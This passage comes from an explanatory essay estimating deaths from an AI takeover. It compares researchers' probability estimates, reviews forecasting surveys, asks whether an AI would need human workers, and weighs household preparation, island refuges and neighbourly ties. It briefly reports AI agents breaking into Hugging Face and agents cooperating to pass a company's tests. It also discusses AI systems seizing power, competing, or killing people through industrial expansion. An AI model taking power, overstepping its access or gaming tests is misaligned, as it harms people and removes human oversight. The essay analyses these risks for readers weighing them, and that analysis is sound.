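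The examples are better evidence against a good future than against survival. Joan would be alive if the values of the 2020s became permanent, though perhaps unhappy. Greenblatt would count her as a survivor even if she lived in a shelter on a ruined planet, which he thinks would take an AI fewer resources than leaving the Earth habitable. Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore about the conditions in which people would survive. The argument about alterations is relevant to the number of deaths, because Greenblatt counts drastic alterations as deaths.

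A more awkward objection, from a reader of Greenblatt's notes, is that an AI could slightly prefer people to live and still prefer an extra galaxy. A billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy with a hundred billion stars. Somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that he means an AI that cares enough to give up the galaxy, as most people would, since hardly anyone would wipe out an inhabited planet to gain one more. His estimate therefore depends on AIs caring that much, and it is still unknown whether training would produce this.

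When a reader asked where his optimism came from, he attributed about 40% of it to AI systems caring about people for their own reasons and 60% to trade. By trade, he means that an AI might keep people alive because it expected to meet aliens who would give it something in return for them, or because of arguments about cooperating with beings it could never contact. Soares thinks this is too specific to be likely, and that an AI with such plans would probably store copies of people's brains, which most people would call dying.

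### Impatient, careless and competing AI systems

A month's delay would be a small loss only for an AI that is willing to wait. An AI that cared mostly about the next year would lose a large part of what it wanted. Greenblatt's partial answer is that impatience also makes takeover less likely, because an impatient AI would gain less from a long struggle for power and might prefer a deal with humans that gave it something sooner.

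An AI could also prefer to keep humans alive but fail to act on that preference. Companies and governments rarely get round to very small tasks that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work, and keeping humans alive might be such a task for an AI. John-Clark Levin thinks people in this debate overestimate how rational AI would be. When current models defy their users, he writes, they have usually lapsed into a confused or malicious persona, so the system that took over might not be reasoning about resources at all. The agents that broke into Hugging Face don't fit this description well, since they seem to have pursued a bad aim quite rationally.

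Competition between AI systems seems the most serious of these problems. Suppose two of them control equal amounts of industry, which doubles every year, and one stops expanding for a month to move people to safety. It ends up about 6% smaller than its rival, and its share of the total falls from 50% to 48.6%. That is a loss of nearly 3% of the share it would have had, tens of millions of times more than a billionth. If the two were at war, it might lose everything by pausing.

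Christiano considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expected one AI to get so far ahead that any fight over resources would be short. Rival systems might also agree to pause together, since each would then keep its share. The agents of July 2026 cooperated without any person telling them to, but they were all trying to pass tests for the same company, and systems with different aims would have more to disagree about.

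### How Greenblatt reaches 50%

Greenblatt starts with industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would fail for reasons like those above:

chance that a slight motive exists and is enough = 85% × 80% = about 70%

He raises this a little because an AI might care about people a lot, or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves roughly a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. A motive to kill adds a 4% chance of extinction and the struggle for power adds about 5%, bringing the total chance of extinction to roughly 25%.

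In the other 75% of cases, he guesses that about 35% of people die, some of them in the struggle and some from industrial expansion that stops short of killing everyone. The sum is:

expected fatalities = 25% + 75% × 35% = about 51%

The result depends heavily on the 85% estimate. Another reader of the notes thought the chance of an AI caring even slightly was no more than 10–15%. The first calculation then gives 8–12%, so industrial expansion would kill most or all people in roughly nine takeovers out of ten, and expected fatalities would be well above 80%. No experiment can yet show which estimate is closer to the truth, because nobody can observe what an AI would do with unlimited power.

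Greenblatt has also lowered his estimate. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people. After more thought, he said he felt closer to a third, and he later reduced it to about 20%. He acknowledges that such figures are rough, and a difference of ten or twenty points between two people means little.

### Levin's prediction of few deaths or nearly total death

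Levin thinks the death toll is unlikely to fall near the middle, between almost no one and almost everyone. People would resist as the oceans heated up, and either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He also argues that societies withstand damage up to a point and then collapse. For example, hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they are full, and an army protects civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses.

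Levin also compares an AI takeover to air accidents. Most accidents kill nobody. Of those that kill at least one person, about half kill everybody on board, and only a few kill around 35% or 50%. Only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces forces that kill about half the passengers, and Levin thinks only a narrow range of AI abilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity.

A plane crash is an imperfect comparison for an AI takeover, because everyone on a plane hits the ground together, whereas people live in very different places and depend on different things. Disasters can kill a large share of a population and leave the rest alive, as the Black Death did when it killed between a third and a half of Europeans. But the plague was not an intelligent opponent that could pursue the survivors. A struggle with an AI could also end once the AI was secure in power and had nothing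 to gain from further deaths.

Levin gives these probabilities:

- 29% that everyone dies, or that only a tiny fraction survive in zoo-like conditions
- 8% that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people
- 63% that it kills fewer than 1%

They add up to 100% and cover all futures with superintelligence, including those without a takeover. He then writes that, given a takeover, expected fatalities come to about 89%. He doesn't show the calculation, but the number comes out if every case with more than 1% dead is a takeover, no other case is, and half of humanity dies on average in the middle group:

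(29% + 8% × 50%) ÷ (29% + 8%) = 33 ÷ 37 = 89%

On this reading, a takeover never comes with few deaths. Levin's two likely outcomes are mostly a world without a takeover, where nearly everyone lives, and a world with one, where nearly everyone dies. If a takeover happens, the chance of extinction or near-extinction is 78% (29 ÷ 37).

But AI systems might take power almost bloodlessly, and some of the 63% could consist of such cases. The result then changes a good deal:

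| Chance of a nearly bloodless takeover | Chance of any takeover | Expected fatalities given a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 89% |
| 10% | 47% | 70% |
| 20% | 57% | 58% |
| 30% | 67% | 49% |

In the last row, Levin's figures give almost the same average as Greenblatt's. That average could also move the other way, because some of the disasters in the 8% might be takeover attempts that people eventually defeated. If all of them were, every takeover in his forecast would end in extinction or very near it.

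### Surveys and forecasts from 2026

Estimates that assume a takeover don't account for how likely one is. Christiano has put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance that most people die because of one at 11%, which fits his view that about half of takeovers would be that deadly. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, put the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35% and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about the death toll. Multiplying 35% by 50% gives Joan roughly a one in six chance of dying because of a takeover.

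Larger panels give much lower figures. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), carried out in May and June 2026. It asked about a catastrophe related to AI that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave these chances:

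| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid case, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. If every such catastrophe killed everyone, that would also be Joan's chance of dying in one. Her chance of dying in an AI takeover must be lower, because these catastrophes also include wars and attacks in which people use AI against each other.

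It is unclear whether to trust people who work on AI takeover or a broad panel of experts. People who work on takeover have thought about it for longer, but many of them chose the work because they already considered the danger high. Panel members may know little about the arguments. Some panel members expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The panel did think a smaller disaster was likely, with the median expert giving a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050.

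Other surveys are weaker evidence about deaths than their headlines suggest. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a 2026 study, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or comparable harm to civilisation, and a single bad hurricane can cost more than $100 billion.

"Doom" is just as loose a term. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, which ran on a web forum in December 2025, about 80% of 21 respondents would not use the word for a future in which AI took control but people lived well. Twelve people estimated the chance of mass loss of life if AGI arrived, with a median of 15%. The sample is tiny, but it shows how two people could report the same chance of doom while expecting different numbers of deaths.

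### What the numbers mean for one person

Differences between Joan and Pavel could affect their chances of surviving a takeover only if it killed part of humanity, such as a third. If it killed either everyone or no one, they would have the same chance of survival.

Suppose an advantage halves a person's risk of dying in takeovers that kill some people but not all. Under Greenblatt's estimates, that risk falls from 35% to 17.5%, which lowers the person's overall chance of dying from 51% to 38%. Under Levin's, the overall chance falls only from 89% to 84%, because 78% of takeovers kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows which set of estimates is closer to the truth.

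Thirteen points is probably too high. An average of 35% could mean that about a third of people die in each of these takeovers, or that nearly everyone dies in some and hardly anyone in others. Greenblatt's figures are a mix of the two. Where industrial expansion kills many people without causing extinction, his figures imply that about 70% die.

Whether an advantage helped someone survive would also depend on what was killing people. During a struggle for power, much of the danger might come from failing supplies, and Achieng's spring and maize could keep her alive when Joan's taps ran dry. They would not help if the whole planet overheated. In that case the only survivors would be the people an AI chose to shelter, and it would have no obvious reason to choose them by income or education. In either case, money would be useful only if somebody still accepted it.

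### Whether an AI in power would need people

An AI might spare people because it needed their work. Humanoid robots were still not very useful in 2026, and AI systems run on chips and electricity that human workers produce. Ajeya Cotra calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could keep maintaining and copying itself after every human had died. This would require robots that could repair power stations, mine quartz and make chips. She wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems would also bring about their own end if they killed everyone before reaching this point. AI systems might, however, take and hold power while they still depended on people for physical work.

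*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by early 2036 and possible by 2031, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. They disagree mainly about robots. Lee points out that a robot is of little use if its elbow motor wears out every week, while a human body can work for decades and heal its cuts. Cotra thinks robots are held back mainly by their software, and that very capable AI might find another route to self-sufficiency, such as tiny machines that copy themselves.

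The number of survivors would depend heavily on how many people the AI needed. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of workers keep today's AI systems running, but she finds it plausible that a largely automated economy could get by with a few thousand. Lee believes it would need far more because the work is scattered around the world. A mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile, and other jobs involve climbing telephone poles or crawling under floors to connect cables.

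Specialists would be the most valuable people at first. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about chip-making machines that no manual contains, such as which settings prevent a particular fault. Lee thinks that if they all vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. But companies have a strong incentive to train AI on what these workers know, so their knowledge might not protect them for long. Joan's experience with insurance claims would be no use to an AI that could already process them.

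Ordinary physical ability might stay useful for longer. Lee expects that AI could run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could affordably replace them. Pavel and Achieng could do such work, but so could almost any healthy adult, so an AI would need people like Pavel but not him in particular. Out of about five billion working-age adults, it would have a job for one in 100 if it wanted 50 million workers, or one in a million if it wanted 5,000.

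Those workers would give the rest of humanity some protection. Fifty million people need food, clothes and medicine, and they would probably stop cooperating if an AI killed their families. Lee hopes that people would refuse to work under such an arrangement. Greenblatt gives the need for human allies during a transitional period as a reason an AI might kill fewer people. But refusing to work would protect people only while the AI needed a great many workers. Cotra notes that once it needed just a few thousand or a few hundred, it could manage with people who had been coerced or had willingly changed sides.

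An AI that seized power in 2027 would need millions of human workers, which would give it a reason to keep people alive. But it would also be weak enough for a counter-attack to threaten it, and Greenblatt expects the struggle to be deadliest in that situation. A much stronger system, with robots for every job, could win while killing few people. It would have no use for Pavel's physical labour, though, so he would survive only if it placed some value on his life.

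## Whether location and preparation would change a person's chances

The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) reported that Anthropic employees had been scouting remote properties for private refuges from AI. Foundations linked to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later went bankrupt, had earlier discussed buying Nauru, a tiny Pacific island state, and building bunkers there for a catastrophe that killed between 50% and 99.99% of humanity. They did not go ahead with the plan.

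Joan can't buy a remote property, let alone an island. She could move to a small town, store supplies or get to know her neighbours, and each would help in some disasters but not others.

### The dispute over preparing at all

In online discussions among people who worry about AI, many think personal preparation is futile because they expect AI to leave either nearly everyone alive or nobody. They think a few outcomes in between might be strange or miserable to live in, but hardly any would involve a small group surviving in bunkers. An AI that started a nuclear war would still be there afterwards to deal with the survivors. It would also be good at keeping its plans secret, so it would already have won by the time people found the shops empty. People who hold this view usually conclude that any spare effort should go into preventing anyone from building such a system.

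Others reply that an AI would avoid unnecessary effort. Killing everyone takes more planning, testing and equipment than killing most people, and even a very intelligent system would need time for experiments. If a quick plan removed the threat from humans, the AI might not bother with a few people in a remote forest who had no electricity and no useful minerals beneath them. A bunker might then be a worse choice than a hut, because its machinery would attract attention.

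*How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* gives different advice for different kinds of AI. If an AI were not hostile to people but wanted their atoms, they should get as far away from it as possible, perhaps on a boat or in a place without ores. If it were hostile only to people who threatened it, such as developers of rival systems, it would probably spare anyone harmless. If a dictatorship had built it to attack one nation, people could move to a neutral country. The essay argues that an AI that considered all humans a threat would no longer do so once it had spread across the internet and nobody could stop it.

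A reader objected that being harmless isn't enough, since people kill harmless ants. To survive, people would have to be valuable to the AI, or killing them would have to take more resources than letting them live. Joan is harmless, but her building stands on land with good power and data connections, which an AI might want.

### Whether remote people would be left alone

The idea that a disaster would kill either nearly everyone or hardly anyone is older than the current worry about AI. Turchin and Green's *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* cites Jebari and Beckstead, who concluded that most catastrophes are either too small or too large for a refuge to be useful.

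That may be true of a takeover by a superintelligent system, as Levin also argues, but AI could cause other disasters. A weaker system might help somebody release a virus, or knock out a country's electricity, without being able to hunt down survivors or having any reason to. A year or more could also pass between the first AGI and systems powerful enough to transform the planet, and food supplies might be disrupted during that time. Preparation might help someone survive these situations even if it couldn't protect them from a superintelligence.

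The argument that an AI would economise is weaker than it looks. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. One search drone for every 10 square kilometres would mean 15 million drones. At $10,000 each, they would cost $150 billion, a little over 0.1% of annual world output. An AI that controlled the world's factories could easily build them. Greenblatt thinks an AI would need few resources to spare humanity, but killing the remaining people would also take few, for much the same reason.

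So remoteness would help mainly if the AI were still short of machines, or had no reason to look for people. The second seems more promising, because people without computers can't build a rival AI. But it would protect only people who could live that way. Joan would probably not survive a winter in a forest with stone tools, and Pavel would run out of inhalers.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes an AI that infects people with engineered diseases and then triggers the diseases with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors in bunkers and on submarines. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that technologies already under development would make such a clean victory much less realistic. Better ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet light can reduce the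 spread of airborne disease, and new tests could tell people within hours that they are infected or detect unknown viruses in the environment.

An AI that knew about the filters might choose another weapon. Still, Buterin's suggestions could help in less extreme cases, including a pandemic that people started with AI's help. They would also work in cities. Joan would benefit if her landlord and the insurer installed filters, though she could hardly equip the building herself.

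No hut or island would be safe if the whole planet became too hot. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines doubled energy use every year, with the extra energy coming from a source such as nuclear fusion, their waste heat would reach a tenth of the absorbed sunlight in just over nine years. That would eventually warm the planet by well over 10°C. The oceans would delay the warming, and an AI might prevent it by moving its industry into space. If it didn't, a remote farm would give its owner some extra years at most.

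In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) considered refuges, underground or in space, that could function without the Earth's surface. The people inside would have to grow their food and deal with their waste in a sealed space, possibly for decades. A state might be able to build such a refuge for a few hundred people, but a household with a cellar could not. If the AI were hostile, even the state's refuge would last only until the AI found it.

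### What research on islands can and can't tell

New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have studied which island nations could survive a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the planet. In their worst case, where American food production falls by almost 99%, only five of the 38 island nations in their data could still produce 2,200 calories per person per day: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Australia could feed another 85 million people. These numbers come from an early version of the study, and the published version changed some of them but kept the main conclusions. Scientists disagree about whether a nuclear war would cool the planet that much.

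Food was one of 13 criteria, along with energy, communications, infrastructure, access to trading partners, manufacturing, social cohesion, social capital, political stability, defence, education, health security and population. Australia had the best average ranking, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. The same three countries lead the ranking of pandemic refuges in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, with scores of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58 out of 1.

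Several of the criteria also apply to a disaster caused by AI. A country that grows its own food and produces its own energy is better off if ships stop arriving, whatever the cause. Social cohesion and a stable government help with rationing, and health security helps if AI has been used to make a virus. Factories and educated workers are useful too, if the factories can run without foreign software.

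Other criteria lose their value or count against a country. Boyd and Wilson measure communications by the share of people who use the internet, which is sensible for a nuclear winter, when people need news. If AI agents were attacking computers, a country that did everything online would be more vulnerable than one that didn't. When Russian hackers disrupted Ukraine's electricity grid, its engineers could switch to manual control, which is often impossible on a more modern grid. Military spending might achieve little against an AI that had got into the weapons' software. Good access to trading partners would not help if the same attack had shut down their ports.

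An island's main attraction is its distance from other places, which helps more against some kinds of attack than others. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 documents on places that might survive global catastrophes, reports that islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people during the Covid-19 pandemic, compared with 194 elsewhere. But Covid-19 took weeks to spread around the world, which gave governments time to close their borders. Boyd and Wilson (2020) note in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* that their ranking left the speed of border closure largely unexplored. An attacker could release a virus in twenty airports on the same day, including Auckland's. A cyberattack on power stations could reach New Zealand through an undersea cable in a fraction of a second.

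Australia also has some of the world's largest deposits of iron ore and lithium. *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* recommends places without ores, so although Australia is the best country for surviving a nuclear winter, it might be one of the first that an expanding machine economy would mine. Nauru looks like a poor choice for almost any disaster because it imports most of its food.

Even New Zealand could do badly if it were cut off. It would have plenty of milk powder, but it depends on imports for refined fuel and many spare parts. As lorries and machines broke down, farmers would find it harder to harvest food and get it to towns. Boyd and Wilson think the country could return to something like eighteenth-century farming. They disagree with the philosopher Toby Ord, who found it hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't keep most of its technology.

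Jehn and colleagues conclude that no place on Earth is resilient against every global catastrophe. Australia comes closest, but it relies on imported fuel and medicine. They acknowledge that Australia and New Zealand appear so often partly because a small group of researchers has concentrated on them. (Boyd co-wrote the review.) Uruguay has hydropower and grows a lot of food, so it might rate well if researchers studied it properly.

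None of this is much use to Joan as advice on where to move, since countries rarely give visas to insurance clerks.

### City or countryside

Moving within a country is easier. Todd recommends securing a safe place outside the cities, building a supportive community, and developing the mental strength to cope with a chaotic period. *How I'm preparing for AGI and ASI*, by contrast, recommends living in a region full of technology, because AI services and humanoid robots may reach places like Shanghai and Los Angeles first, and advises against buying property at all.

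If AI goes well, someone in a big city may get a household robot a year or two before someone in a village. But the village is safer if supplies fail. Jehn and colleagues warn that cities can quickly become "death traps" once deliveries stop.

Cities also have the hospitals. Crowding seems to increase the number of infections in a pandemic, but the research that Jehn and colleagues review doesn't show that it necessarily increases the death rate. Pavel's town has fewer people to catch a virus from, but it is farther from an intensive care unit. For someone with asthma, it is hard to say which matters more. The countryside might not stay quiet, since a long breakdown would send many people out of the cities to look for food.

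Joan would find the move expensive. She has $4,000, but suppose she needed $6,000 for a deposit, a van and a used car. Her rent might fall from $830 a month to $500, but running the car could use up most of the saving. She would also leave the dense job market where she has the best chance of finding new office work. If she moved while the insurer still employed her and then spent a year looking for work, she would lose another $24,000.

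Moving wouldn't make her a farmer, either. At the potato yield assumed for Pavel's plot, she would need about 460 square metres to feed herself for a year, and a beginner who got half that yield would need more than 900. A rented cottage rarely comes with that much land. She would have to learn to recognise blight, save seed potatoes and keep the crop from rotting over the winter, and one bad mistake could leave her hungry by March. Learning this takes several seasons, so she would need to start while food was still cheap and the effort seemed pointless.

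Joan would have more reason to move if she lost her job and nobody was hiring clerks. She would have no wage to give up, and cheaper housing would make her savings last longer. But thousands of other former clerks might decide to move too. A reader of *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* expected land and rent to stay expensive even as automation made most goods cheap. If that reader is right, people who wait may find no cheap cottages left.

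For most people like Joan, arranging somewhere to go would be better than moving now. If a relative in a small town agreed to take her in, she could keep her wage and still leave the city in an emergency. She would have to leave early, though, because trains and petrol pumps would stop working if the power failed.

Pavel already has much of what Todd recommends, and he would probably be worse off if he moved to a city to look for better work. He would pay rent again, and he would give up a stove, a vegetable plot and a town where farmers know him.

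### What preparation is worth

Household preparation is useful only if things go badly wrong and individual action can still help, as it might in a pandemic or after a large cyberattack. Joan's stored rice won't help her if everyone dies or if life goes on much as before. Since nobody can predict which of these will happen, she should choose things that are cheap and useful in many emergencies. Perhaps a week of effort and a few hundred pounds would be enough.

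The same reasoning can be written as a sum:

gain = sum of (probability of each situation × reduction in the risk of dying)

The table applies it to Joan over ten years, assuming she spends $400 on household supplies and a week preparing. All the inputs are illustrative, although the 0.1% is close to the death rate in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria.

| Situation | Probability | Risk of dying, unprepared | Risk of dying, prepared | Gain in percentage points |
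|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 78% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Regional failure lasting months | 15% | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.0045 |
| Disaster that kills a tenth of people | 4% | 10% | 8% | 0.08 |
| Disaster that kills everyone | 3% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

In total, the preparation raises her chance of surviving by about 0.085 percentage points, or one in 1,200. If her week is worth the roughly $460 the insurer pays her for one, the full cost is $860. That comes to about $1 million for each life saved. American regulators often consider it worth spending more than $10 million to prevent one death, so the preparation is good value.

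Nearly all the gain comes from the disaster that kills a tenth of people, and sceptics about preparation think such a partial disaster is very unlikely. If its probability were 0.4% instead of 4%, the chance of saving her life would fall to one in 8,000, and the cost per life saved would rise to about $7 million. The supplies would still be worth buying, though less clearly. They would also spare her some misery in an ordinary winter storm, a benefit these figures don't include.

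Suppose moving to the countryside would lower her risk of dying in the partial disaster from 8% to 4%, and make no difference otherwise. Her overall risk would fall by 0.16 percentage points, nearly twice the reduction from the supplies. But if the move cost $6,000 and a year's wages, the total would be $30,000, or about $19 million per life saved. If she had already lost her job and had no prospect of another, the move would cost only the $6,000, or less than $4 million per life saved, but she would still need to find the money. An AI researcher who could buy a cottage and keep a well-paid job would have a much easier decision.

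Joan needs her money for rent and blood-pressure tablets. If she spent it all on a shelter, she could no longer buy the tablets and could die of a stroke in the 78% of cases in which there was no disaster. This risk counts against the argument, made by some advocates of preparation, that even a remote chance of survival justifies spending all one's time and money on preparing.

### Neighbours, family and local organisations

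Knowing the neighbours costs almost no money, and the evidence that it helps in a disaster is better than the evidence for most bunker supplies. After the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, around 35,000 people needed rescuing from collapsed buildings. Relatives and neighbours, who were already there and knew who slept in which room, pulled out about 27,000 of them, by a widely quoted estimate.

In July 1995, a heatwave killed more than 700 people in Chicago. The epidemiologist Jan Semenza and colleagues compared people who died with similar people from the same neighbourhoods who survived. Living alone was associated with roughly twice the risk of dying, while people who had friends nearby or took part in group activities were safer. Some of that difference may be due to health, since very ill people tend to go out less. The sociologist Eric Klinenberg compared two neighbouring poor districts,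 where about 40 and 4 people per 100,000 died. He attributed the lower rate partly to busy streets and shops that drew old people out of their homes. The comparison rests on only about twenty deaths, so chance could have played a part.

Social ties can matter to survival even when a hostile group controls the food. The economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn studied Union soldiers in Confederate prison camps during the American Civil War and found that men with more friends in the camp were more likely to survive.

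Jehn and colleagues cite research in which people's trust in one another and in their government was among the main predictors of how well countries did early in the Covid-19 pandemic. They also found that low inequality and social cohesion were linked to better outcomes in several kinds of catastrophe. The effects of trust, low inequality and cohesion are difficult to separate from those of wealth and good government, which tend to occur in the same places.

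In Joan's building, the tenants could agree who would carry water up to people who can't manage the stairs. Ten households could share one camping stove in the courtyard, so nobody would have to risk cooking on one indoors. One of the tenants might be a nurse. A tenants' association, a church or a union branch would make this easier, because it has a list of members, perhaps a hall, and people used to organising. The tenants would need to arrange some of this beforehand and on paper, because a group chat wouldn't work without a phone signal.

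Such groups don't help everyone. The political scientist Daniel Aldrich found that after the 2004 tsunami, village councils in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu got aid to their members quickly but often left out widows and Dalits, who belong to the lowest castes. A newcomer from the city could be left out in a similar way if Pavel's town had to ration food. Todd's advice to find a safe place and build a community therefore takes years to follow properly. Pavel has lived among his neighbours for a long time and mended many of their fences, so they would have reason to help him.

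Close ties have other limits. Neighbours who visit each other during a pandemic can spread the disease. Relatives can support someone who has lost a job, but if Joan's whole family did office work in the same city, they might all lose their wages in the same year. A cousin who worked on a farm would be more useful. In return, Joan could offer the cousin's family a bed near the city's hospitals, and this would cost both of them little more than a few train tickets a year.
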